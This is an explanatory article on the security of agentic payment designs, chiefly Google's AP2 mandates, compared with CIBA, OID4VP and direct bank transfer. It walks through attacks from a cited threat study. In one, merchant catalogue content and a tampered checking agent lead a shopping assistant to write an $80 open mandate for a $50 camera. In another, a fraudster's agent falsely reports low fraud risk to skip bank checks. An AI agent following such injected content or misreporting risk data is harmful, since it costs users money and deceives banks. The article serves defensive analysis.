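The standard limits don't include "near the harbour" or "refundable", but the user could list the hotels she would accept, and developers can define new kinds of limit.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also leaves several gaps:

- **Repeated use:** An assistant must not use one open mandate for a second purchase unless it receives a rejection for the first. The payment companies MAY refuse overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The binding rule therefore falls on the assistant, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker.
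- **Chains of agents:** Passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another is outside the specification. If the assistant hands the shopping to another agent, that agent can't sign with the assistant's key.
- **Separate merchants:** An open Checkout Mandate can't cover several checkouts. A vacation with a separate hotel, airline and taxi company needs three.
- **Units:** AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its own examples gives it as 100.50. A developer who copies the example could set a limit that is wrong by a factor of 100.

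### How a valid mandate can still be wrong

A signature proves that nobody changed a mandate after the user approved it, but it doesn't protect the information the assistant used to write the mandate. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed AP2 version 0.2 and listed 48 threats, rating eight as high risk in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own.

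In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and then leaves the assistant to buy it:

1. The assistant includes a second agent that compares each mandate with the user's request. A careless or malicious software update has told this agent to accept differences that seem justified.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need an authorization of up to $80. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
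3. The assistant writes an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation and gives no warning.
5. The trusted surface shows an expected price of $50, a ceiling of $80 and no fixed payee. The user approves.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Every signature is valid, and AP2 limits the loss because the merchant can't charge more than $80. But even though the screen hid nothing, the user approved a limit $30 higher than she wanted.

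Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee restriction, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. The last check is difficult if she gave her limit only in conversation, because the trusted surface can't use a language model to interpret what she said or rely on the assistant to report it. She would have to type "$50" into the trusted surface herself, but that small effort would set a limit that no merchant could change by persuading an agent.

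Another demonstration weakens the bank's own checks. Payment Mandates can include data about the risk of fraud, which according to AP2's documentation comes from the trusted surface. In Google's sample software, however, the shopping agent fills in this field, and nothing verifies it. A fraudster with a stolen card number could run their own agent and report a low risk and a completed identity check. A payment company that believed this report would skip the code or fingerprint check meant to stop the fraud. Companies can prevent this by accepting risk data only if a source they trust has signed it.

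The count of eight high-risk threats depends on an unusual scoring method, which averages a threat's ordinary severity with a score for how much it involves agent behaviour. Reusing a mandate has an ordinary severity of 8.9 out of 10, and misleading the assistant before it writes one has 8.3. After averaging, reuse by a single agent scores 6.3 and misleading the assistant scores 7.2, so only misleading the assistant counts as high risk. A bank that used this list to set priorities could put too little effort into blocking reused mandates.

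### How the designs compare

The table compares the designs for a single hotel payment, except for the OID4VP row, which covers a request for personal data. It assumes that each design works as intended and that the user's device is secure.

| Design | Prompts | What the user sees | What the service can verify | What a compromised agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired booking (Louck and colleagues) | 2 | The assistant's request, then the bank's | The token's scope and her code or fingerprint | Make any payment that fits the scope and that she confirms |
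| Task-bound token (AGNTCY, not yet available) | 1 | The action and her original goal | The action, the target and the agents involved | Take the approved action when it no longer makes sense |
| CIBA | 1 | The client and the permissions it wants | That she approved on her device | Use everything the permissions allow |
| OID4VP with her own wallet | 1 | The credential requested | Who issued the credential and that she presented it | Misuse the data after receiving it |
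| AP2, user present | 1 | The exact purchase and price | The signatures, purchase and amount | Steer her towards a poor offer |
| AP2, user away | 1, in advance | The limits on the purchase | The signatures and limits | Make a poor purchase within the limits |
| Direct transfer | 1 | The bank's own page | Her login and the payment details | Send her to a fake page |

The bank may add a security check of its own to an AP2 payment, which would raise the number of prompts to two.

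When the user is present, direct transfer and AP2 give her similar protection, and direct transfer is simpler. According to AP2's specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mandates in this case. Mandates are more useful when she is away, because an ordinary checkout can't enforce limits that she set in advance. With CIBA, she can be away from the conversation but has to answer her phone.

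These designs can also work together. A bank could receive a Rich Authorization Request for a €60 payment to one hotel, use CIBA to show those details on the user's phone, and then pay the hotel without giving any agent a token. The user would get one prompt, written by her bank, and a compromised booking agent would have no payment credential to steal.

All of these designs depend on the user noticing when a request is wrong, but their published accounts report no tests of this with users. The eight participants in Aviv and colleagues' study were experts who rated the severity of threats. The camera attack works only if the user accepts an $80 ceiling for a $50 camera, and the researchers assume that she does. An experiment could show people mandates like this one and count how many notice the higher ceiling or the missing payee.
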